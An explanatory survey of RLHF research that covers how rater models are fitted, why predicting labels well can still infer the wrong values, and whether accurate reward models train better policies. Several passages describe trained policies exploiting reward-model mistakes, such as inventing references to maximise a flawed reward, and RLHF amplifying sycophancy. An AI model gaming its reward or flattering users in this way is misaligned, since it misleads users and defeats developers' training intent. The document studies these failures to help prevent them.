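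For chatbots, developers usually do the same computation whether they interpret the score as a reward or as an advantage. They score each answer by itself and train the policy to write high-scoring answers, without counting later turns of the conversation. Ignoring later turns needs some justification if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, because the raters have then already taken those turns into account. A team that collects labels on single answers therefore has little to gain from choosing between the two interpretations.

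The choice of rater model matters more when raters judge an unfinished task, such as an agent's first twenty actions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a regret model of raters suits training language models to reason, because people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by where it seems to be heading.

### Changing the raters to fit the model

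A mismatch between raters and a rater model can be reduced by changing either the model or how people label. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used the same delivery task and randomly assigned people to follow partial return, follow regret or label as usual.

In the first experiment, raters saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Calculating these values requires knowing the true rewards, so the experiment was only a proof of concept. In the second, raters learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 12 pairs with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs without help. In the third, raters received the same training but then switched to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards. The last experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which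 path do you prefer?", while the others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often the clip with the higher partial return, or the lower regret, was the one raters preferred.

| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Usual raters | Influenced raters | Resulting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
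| Showed the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Taught the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Taught the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Taught the rule, then changed the task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Taught the rule, then changed the task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
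| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

In all four experiments, raters who labelled as usual followed regret more closely than partial return. This repeats the main prediction result from 2022 with new raters, although several researchers ran both studies.

The design is also a better test of whether fit affects the policy, because the rater model stays the same while the labels change. In the first experiment, which had about 40 people per group, better fit went with better policies under both models. The connection was weaker in the other experiments, which had only nine or ten people per group. Teaching partial return made the labels much more predictable but led to worse policies. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of suitable early-ending clips, and adding 50 simulated labels on such clips improved the policies. Teaching regret before the change of task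 did not improve fit but led to better policies. The researchers judged the policies by comparing performance curves rather than with statistical tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the training did not simply teach people the rewards better, because everyone had already passed a comprehension test. Better knowledge of the rewards should also have made one group's labels the most predictable under both rater models, but in the experiments where the interventions worked, each model best predicted the group that had been steered towards it.

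Trying to influence how raters judge can also have the opposite effect. In a further experiment, the delivery map had tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. The researchers asked some raters "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would judge the paths by where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. Instead, the labels moved significantly towards regret, which excludes luck.

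These results complicate the idea that a rater model should fit the rater. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express their values, not the values themselves, and that labels always depend partly on the interface. Even a perfect model of ordinary raters might be impractical to train with, and it could then be worthwhile to have people follow a simpler rule. The paper also suggests collecting labels under more than one rule. For example, a developer could use partial return labels to learn that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret labels to learn that buying the ticket was a mistake.

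Raters may follow a rule they don't believe in. After training, they reported how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 among raters taught regret and 4.2 among those taught partial return. The two rules predicted their groups' labels almost equally well, at 75.4% and 75.5%, so the prediction scores did not reflect this difference in agreement.

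In an extreme case, a team could tell raters always to choose the longer answer. A rater model based on length would then predict held-out labels almost perfectly, but the labels wouldn't show what people want. A prediction score is therefore evidence about raters working under particular instructions, and a fair comparison needs labels collected under the same instructions. In the delivery task, the researchers could check influenced labels against the true rewards. A chatbot team can't do this, but it can ask people who never saw the instructions to compare the resulting policies.

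## Why a model that predicts choices well can infer the wrong values

Two rater models can make identical predictions but imply different values. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a long answer with an error to a short correct one. They may value length, or they may value correctness but miss most errors and be swayed by length.

More comparisons of the same kind may not settle the matter. Suppose 81% of raters prefer the longer answer when two answers differ only in length, and 65% prefer the correct one when they differ only in correctness. In log-odds, extra length is then worth 1.45 and correctness 0.6. The difference is 0.85, which gives the original 70%. The length model treats these numbers as the raters' values:

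P(long wrong answer preferred) = σ(1.45 − 0.6) = 70%

In the missed-errors model, raters place no value on length and value correctness at 3. But they perceive only a fifth of any difference in correctness, and length adds 1.45 to the log-odds as a bias:

P(long wrong answer preferred) = σ(1.45 − 0.2 × 3) = 70%

The models make the same predictions for all three kinds of pair, so they have the same log loss however many labels the team holds out. But training a policy on the length model's rewards favours the long wrong answer over the short correct one, while training it on the missed-errors model's rewards favours the correct answer and doesn't reward length.

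### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns what the person wants into what they do and includes their biases and mistakes. A rater model is a planner for judgments. An observer sees only the person's behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward.

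A person's behaviour fits the theory that they want nothing and just happen to act as they do, the theory that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment, and the theory that they want the opposite and fail every time. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so all these theories predict perfectly and further data can't help the observer choose between them.

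Choosing the simplest theory doesn't solve the problem, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the theory. Any complete theory is enough to calculate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd theories come close to this minimum, because they add only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour. A reasonable theory probably needs more, since it has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for something, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. There is an argument that reasonable theories are longer, but no proof, and the whole result assumes a sensible programming language, because a contrived one could make any theory short.

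Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to a theory's length, so a reasonable theory is about as simple as its exact opposite. In the Luce-Shepard model, σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), we can make this reversal by multiplying β and every reward by −1, which changes no predictions. Raters would then want bad answers but tend to choose whichever answer they like less. This is implausible, but held-out labels can't rule it out, so developers exclude it by assuming that β is positive.

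Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative", meaning that it concerns values or rationality and can't be deduced from observations alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share many such assumptions. Their result therefore doesn't rule out learning values from behaviour, as long as the developer also supplies assumptions of this kind.

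### Biases that all raters share

A less extreme version of the problem affects ordinary preference data. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models each rater as having their own bias towards some attribute of an answer, such as length. The log-odds of a choice are the difference in reward plus the rater's bias. The paper proves that the labels are enough to infer how much more biased one rater is than another, provided the raters judge enough pairs in common. The average bias remains unknown, because if every rater's bias rises by 1 and the reward for the attribute falls by 1, every predicted label stays the same.

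Moving 0.85 from bias into reward does change the trained policy. Ferrara and colleagues extend direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on labels without a separate reward model and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the move multiplies the policy's odds of producing an answer with the attribute, rather than the same answer without it, by e^(0.85/0.5), or about 5.5. By default, their method keeps the attribute about as common as it was before preference training, but a developer can also set a target rate. They describe the choice of rate as normative and say that the labels can't determine it.

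To test the method, researchers added signatures to answers and simulated 60 raters biased towards certain names. Ordinary DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while their method kept it to 55%. This is good evidence that the method can remove a known bias, because the researchers had planted the bias themselves.

The evidence from real raters is harder to interpret. On MultiPref, a public dataset, DPO made the same model's answers 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one). The new method removed about half of this increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody knows how much of the increase was unwanted.

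Ferrara and colleagues therefore compare how well the trained policy's implicit rewards predict held-out labels on pairs that differ in length and on pairs that don't. With DPO, accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher when the lengths differed, but their method reduced the gap to two points or less. A smaller gap shows that the policy relies less on length. But if raters really did value length, good rewards would predict their choices better when lengths differed, so closing the gap would be a mistake.

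### When the right explanation predicts worse

A model with the wrong values can sometimes predict choices better than one with the right values. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models, imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal can score lower if it is slightly wrong about how the person plans. The first model's mistake becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will keep doing the boring task.

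More detailed data might favour the correct goal, since how people do a task often shows its purpose. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable but not fully reassuring. They point out that language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models that used grammatical trees, even though sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory.

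Their other main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, an observer who assumes she is rational apart from random error will be almost certain that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the observer's estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it began, because the model now treats the whole sequence of choices as very noisy. An observer who allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

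Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, argues that the account of people's mistakes is the most important part of inferring their goals. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation, and asks how to work out roughly what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers even this version wide open. An AI system could use the table to copy the person perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and more accurate predictions don't help with that.

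Christiano accepts that treating people's mistakes as random noise can be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. Presumably, judging a short factual answer is more like driving, and judging a long legal argument is more like the other two tasks.

### How much an error in the rater model matters

Every rater model is wrong to some extent, so a team also needs to know which errors are harmful. The proof in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error can ruin the inferred reward depends on a very contrived person. This person behaves as the model assumes except at the exact actions that the researchers happened to record. For more natural behaviour, the paper proves that

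expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the extra log loss from using the assumed model in place of the true one, and c is a positive constant. The main condition is that choices respond to rewards in a consistent direction. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not make them more likely to choose vanilla. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, although the paper includes a simple navigation task where it fails.

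The bound measures the model's error at the true rewards, so it supports choosing rater models by held-out log loss less than it seems to. Suppose the missed-errors model in the opening example is correct. With the true rewards, the Bradley-Terry model gives the long wrong answer a σ(−3), or 5%, probability of being chosen, and its log loss on that pair is about 2.15. With fitted rewards, its log loss is 0.611, the lowest possible. A team that doesn't know the true rewards can compute only the log loss with fitted rewards.

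The paper found that the inferred reward improves along with the human model, and this held for ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The result is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers assumed that the correct human model would identify it.

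In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out which errors in a model of human choice are harmless when inferring rewards from actions. They call an error tolerable if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward, or if it ranks all policies in the same order. With the usual model of noisy choice, assuming the wrong noise level doesn't change the ranking. That model also identifies the best policies correctly whenever people choose the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally.

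For a very broad class of models, a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions will lead to, can make the inferred reward wrong. The analysis treats small and large errors in the reward alike, so it doesn't show how much harm a slightly wrong discount rate would do. It also concerns actions rather than comparisons. Even so, it suggests that a team should worry less about exactly how noisy its raters are than about what they know and how far ahead they look.

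Biases can even make people's behaviour more informative about their values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this in simulations, because researchers can't give a real person a chosen bias or observe their true rewards. In one simulation, far-sighted drivers merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they valued. Short-sighted drivers tried to overtake only if they cared enough about speed, so their driving revealed their preference. Guessing evenly among the four possible reward functions gives a log loss of 1.386. Watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead reduced this only to 1.383, compared with 0.690 for drivers who planned three steps ahead.

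These figures assume that the observer knows about the short-sightedness. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than those from ignoring the behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even when its assumed strength was wrong. But they told the simulated observer which type to assume, and a team with only ordinary labels may not know which type applies.

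### Adding assumptions about mistakes

One way to separate people's values from their mistakes is to assume a cause for the mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan for a while, act, and then plan again. An observer can then infer a person's goal even from a plan that fails. Ho and Griffiths describe a broader theory, resource rationality, in which people maximise expected utility within the limits of their time and mental capacity.

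A team could similarly assume that raters miss errors because checking takes effort. Using answers that take between ten seconds and a minute to check, it could estimate how much raters value correctness and how much effort deters them. It would then hold both estimates fixed and predict labels on answers that take five minutes to check. Raters should miss more errors on these answers if effort is the problem, but not if they simply care little about correctness. Accurate predictions would support the assumption about effort, but the team would still be assuming that raters who skip the checking are making a mistake by their own standards.

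### Changing the conditions

A more direct test is to change what raters know. The team fits both models to ordinary labels, holds the rewards fixed, and predicts how often raters will choose the long wrong answer in new conditions.

| Condition | Length model | Missed-errors model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelling | 70% | 70% |
| Raters perceive half of the difference in correctness | 70% | 49% |
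| Raters perceive all of it | 70% | 18% |

Pointing out the error to a random half of the raters would approximate the last row, but it might also hint that the team wants them to choose the other answer. Giving them more time and a link to a reliable source is a weaker change but less likely to give that hint.

Collecting labels under different conditions can reveal other biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers why raters might reward answers that agree with the views in a prompt. If raters prefer answers that match their own views, the bias should be strongest when they wrote the prompt themselves. A team can test this by having the person who wrote the prompt and other people label the same pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels change with a rater's state during the work. Giving raters the same pairs at the start and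 end of a shift, in random order, would show whether tiredness makes them favour longer answers.

Some changes of conditions won't show which model infers the right values. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user notices 90% of its successes but mistakes 30% of its failures for successes. The user then perceives a success rate of 60%, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60% of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't reliably tell these two users apart, however long they watch.

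Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with strong enough confirmation bias dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can make this test as reliable as they like with a long enough run of failures, provided the user starts out confident enough in the option. The test cannot distinguish an unbiased user from one who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly, because both give up.

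Even a model that passes every such test may infer the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue even if an effective treatment for smoking existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many conditions, but someone who knows about addiction might well reject it. They mention a proposal to rely on the choices people make after thinking for longer, consulting experts or trying the options out. For rater models, this suggests testing on held-out labels collected after raters have had time and help to review their first choices, though someone still has to decide which kind of help counts.

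### Asking raters for their reasons

Labels don't record raters' reasons, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also notes, but a team can ask raters for them. Suppose some raters chose the longer of two answers without knowing that it contained an error. Those who chose it because it seemed more accurate should switch after learning about the error, but those who chose it for its detail may not. The team can record the raters' reasons, predict who will switch, and then reveal the error. If the reasons don't improve on predictions from the labels alone, the team has little cause to trust the reasons.

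People may not know their own reasons. A rater swayed by length might sincerely say that the longer answer seemed more accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann add that what people say about their values can change with the order of the questions. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox in which some participants changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. Stated reasons are therefore further evidence about values, and the team needs a model of how people give them.

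### Using tasks with known answers

The clearest tests use tasks where the researchers know what raters ought to choose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used questions designed to expose cognitive biases. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first.

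In one experiment, researchers paired each correct answer with a biased one and simulated labels that favoured the biased answer by three to one. On held-out labels generated the same way, a reward model that always preferred the biased answer would be 75% accurate, while one that always preferred the correct answer would be 25% accurate. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the wrong reward model, and the mistake could be detected only by checking against the known correct answers.

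Horter and colleagues instead used a language model to estimate how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the labels it rated as likely biased. The policies they trained this way chose biased answers less often than policies trained without the adjustment. The language model's estimates were sometimes systematically backwards for a type of bias, so they corrected them using 20 examples of each type with known answers. No people labelled the data, so the experiment tests how the method responds to biased labels rather than how well it describes real raters.

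For real raters, a team can assign the values, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery experiment. It could pay people for each correct answer they choose and nothing for length. If they still pick the long wrong answer 70% of the time, most of those choices are mistakes, and the team can measure the length bias directly. It can then hold this bias fixed in the rater model, infer values from the labels on half of the questions, and check them against the payments on the other half. Paid raters will probably check answers more carefully than usual, so the bias in ordinary labels may be larger.

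## Whether reward models that predict labels better train better policies

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about eight minutes to test a typical reward model and two days on 16 GPUs to train each policy. Because testing is much faster, most teams pick the reward model that predicts held-out labels most accurately and assume it will train the best policy. Since 2024, several research groups have tested this assumption by comparing the policies that different reward models produce.

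A policy can use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the reward model selects one, so the policy stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely, often through proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The assumption that reward models that predict labels better lead to better answers holds fairly well for best-of-N sampling and much less well for reinforcement learning.

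### The first tests

Nobody knows people's true rewards, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models to stand in for people. They trained ten from the same language model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every one of the ten then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect estimates of it. For each of the 90 pairings, the researchers measured how often the estimate and the true reward agreed about which of two answers was better. They also measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it used the estimate:

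(result with the estimate − starting policy) / (result with the true reward − starting policy)

Each term is an average true reward. If using the true reward raises the average from 1 to 3 and using the estimate raises it from 1 to 2.2, the policy has achieved 60% of the possible improvement.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and the most accurate one often didn't produce the best policy. The researchers gave the most accurate model's policy a score of 1 if it ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The score averaged 0.63 with best-of-N sampling and 0.52 with PPO. A policy that always ranked second would average 0.5.

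*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. Separate, highly accurate models scored the results. The paper suggests that moderate accuracy makes training more balanced and stable, but later work offers more precise explanations.

### How a rare error can ruin a policy

Wen and colleagues distinguish the error of a reward model from the regret of a policy, which is the improvement lost by training on the wrong reward. A small error doesn't guarantee small regret, because the error is averaged over the answers in the test set and training changes which answers the policy produces.

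Suppose a chatbot invents references in one of every 10,000 answers. The reward model scores these answers 10 and ordinary answers about 0, and it ranks the ordinary answers perfectly. Only 0.02% of random pairs include an answer with invented references, so the reward model is 99.98% accurate. A test on 5,000 pairs would include one mistake on average. But a policy trained only to maximise this reward would invent references in every answer.

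The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps only if it is strong enough. With a penalty of strength λ, the highest-scoring policy multiplies the odds of inventing references by e^(10/λ). If λ is 1, that factor is about 22,000, and the policy invents references in 69% of its answers. If λ is 2, the factor is about 148, and the policy invents references in 1.5% of its answers.

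Best-of-N sampling can select only from answers the policy has already written, so it makes any given answer at most N times as common. If a policy invents references 0.01% of the time, best-of-16 sampling would return them at most 0.16% of the time. This limit is one reason to expect a reward model's accuracy to predict the results of best-of-N sampling better than those of reinforcement learning.

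### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model that makes no errors can also train a policy poorly. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy, makes those that score above the policy's average more likely, and makes the others less likely. If all the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly the same reward, none is far above or below average, so the policy hardly changes.

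Razin and colleagues use reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward on the same prompt. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on the order of the rewards, reward variance depends on how far apart they are.

Take a prompt with three possible answers. Raters prefer A to B and B to C.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Accurate reward model | Flawed reward model |
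|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 20% | 1.00 | 1 |
| B: correct but muddled | 80% | 0.98 | −1 |
| C: wrong | Almost never | −1.00 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The flawed model ranks only two correctly, because it puts C above B. But the policy almost never writes C, so only the difference between A and B matters for training. That difference is 0.02 in the accurate model and 2 in the flawed one. The reward variance is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.02² (about 0.00006) with the accurate model and 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² (0.64) with the flawed one.

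In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each answer, one training step raises the log-odds of A over B by

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (difference in reward) × (step size)

With a step size of 1, the flawed model raises the share of A from 20% to 32% in one step, while the accurate model raises it to 20.1%. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training with either model would eventually make the policy write A, but it would take about 100 times as long with the accurate model. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the accurate model would raise the odds of A by a factor of only e^(0.02/0.1), or 1.22, and the share of A would stop at 23%.

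Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem. If the policy writes four answers, at least one of them is A 59% of the time, and both reward models then choose A. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

Which reward model works better also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose a weaker policy writes C 80% of the time, B 20% of the time and almost never A. The accurate model scores B 1.98 higher than C, so training with it quickly leads the policy to write B. Training with the flawed model leads the policy to write C even more often.

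Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both points. For any reward, including the true one, the time needed to raise its average by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times longer. This result covers language models in general, but the proofs that an inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfect one, and that different policies need different reward models, assume the simpler kind of policy in the example. All the proofs assume that training uses exact averages, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

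Log loss might have caught the problem that accuracy missed in the three-answer example. If 88% of raters prefer A to B, the accurate model's rewards imply only a 50.5% probability that a rater prefers A under the Bradley-Terry model, and its log loss on that pair is 0.686. The flawed model's rewards imply 88%, and its log loss is 0.365. A team that measured log loss on pairs of the policy's own answers would see that the accurate model gave A and B rewards that were too close together.

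### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs from the policy and answer pairs from other models. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale so that no reward model would have a high variance just because its numbers were bigger.

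| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with rewards moved closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained on the sixth model improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate models, even though the sixth model ranked every pair correctly. Over the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on ArmoRM itself also produced slower improvement than training on one of the imperfect models. This advantage didn't last with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect models and sometimes fell.

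Some reward models were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own. They trained policies poorly, and the policies tended to exploit the reward models' mistakes. A public benchmark made up of other models' answers would have ranked these reward models above better ones.

After one pass, the correlation with improvement in the true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations show that accuracy can be a very poor guide, but they shouldn't be taken as typical, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy.

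High variance isn't enough to make a reward model effective either. A reward model that scored answers at random would have high variance but wouldn't improve the policy. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but this didn't lead to a higher true reward. Different reward models worked best for different policies.

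### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning compared

The largest comparison uses RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the results of best-of-16 sampling on seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. They used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a positive correlation with best-of-N results, in counselling conversations that run over several sessions.

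Reinforcement learning gave very different results. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the model Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
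| Built from Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them improved the policy only slightly. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model but had different later training. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't close the gap.

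Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built from, but this doesn't explain why a reward model from a different lineage than the policy does so much harm. Such reward models may separate Tulu's own answers poorly, which would fit the theory of reward variance. Measuring the variance for each of the 17 reward models would test this. Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

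Among the nine reward models in the first row, those with higher scores did not train better policies. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored 55.6, and the correlation between score and policy performance is −0.26, too weak to mean much with nine models. Across all 17, the correlation is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1. A study that includes some terrible reward models will tend to find a strong correlation, even if accuracy is little help in choosing among the good ones.

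Results for individual users are weaker still. Ma and colleagues tested six reward models on their benchmark of personal preferences and then used each with a small language model. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language model's results was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. They describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor, mainly because it did better than two earlier ones and correctly identified the best reward model. But the least accurate reward model, which was right only 54% of the time on average, came second with both methods, and PPO with two of the others made the policy worse. The correlations are imprecise because they cover only six reward models, although each accuracy figure comes from hundreds of pairs and is fairly precise.

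### Which answers to test on

Some tests of accuracy predict policy performance much better than others. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of testing 14 reward models on maths problems, to see which predicted how far each model's scores would drift from actual correctness as it chose from more answers. This drift was closely related to the results of both best-of-64 sampling and PPO.

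The maths questions in the original RewardBench pair a human-written solution with a wrong answer from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Scores on this test explained only 3% of the variation in drift. One reason is that the two answers look so different that a reward model could often tell them apart without checking the maths. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407.

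Kim and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and took each wrong answer from a randomly chosen model. The share of variation explained rose to 82%, and to 94% when the correct answer had to beat nine wrong ones. The variety of the wrong answers mattered more than their number. The test explained 91% of the variation with three wrong answers from different models, but 21% with one wrong answer written in three styles.

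The tests that best predicted drift weren't the best at predicting the results of policies trained with PPO. One test explained almost 90% of the variation in drift but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. A team that keeps refining its test to match one measure may therefore make the test worse at predicting the results of the policy the team wants.

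Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the test answers matters too. The most informative pairs for best-of-N sampling contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good answer and a middling one. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model soon has to score mostly good answers.

The subject of the prompts used to measure accuracy also matters, at least for best-of-N sampling. Reward models' accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results on maths, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. With PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts was only weakly correlated with the maths results (0.15), perhaps because training on one subject changes how the policy answers questions on others.

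An average score across subjects can also hide a weakness that training will exploit. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic scores, which focus on where a reward model does badly, predict policy performance better than average scores do.

### The right label for the wrong reason

Two reward models can have the same accuracy on the same test while relying on different features of the answers. This is easier to see in some recent reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone upset about a terrible presentation. A reward model chooses a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, as people would, but its written reasoning is that the sympathetic reply's bulleted list is easier to scan. A policy trained on this judgment could learn to write more lists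 instead of being kinder.

Lai and colleagues compared two public reward models of this kind, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The models' accuracies were 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and within a percentage point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers then used each model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks of science, coding, instruction following and conversation, while the average performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

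To find out why, they had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each label and checked whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match the reference for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices and 59% of RRM-32B's. When only correct choices with matching reasons were counted, Qwen3-14B scored 44.5% and RRM-32B scored 30.6%.

This stricter score correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. But the experiment covered only seven reward models, and much of the gap comes from one of them, RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures give correlations of about 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy can fail to identify a reward model that will ruin a policy, but much weaker evidence that sound reasons matter more than accuracy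 among the other six.

Lai and colleagues also trained reward models in two ways, rewarding either any correct choice or only correct choices with sound reasons. The first method raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. The second raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29%. Policies trained with the first and second reward models averaged 59.4 and 61.7 on the benchmarks, compared with 59.1 for the original Qwen3-14B.

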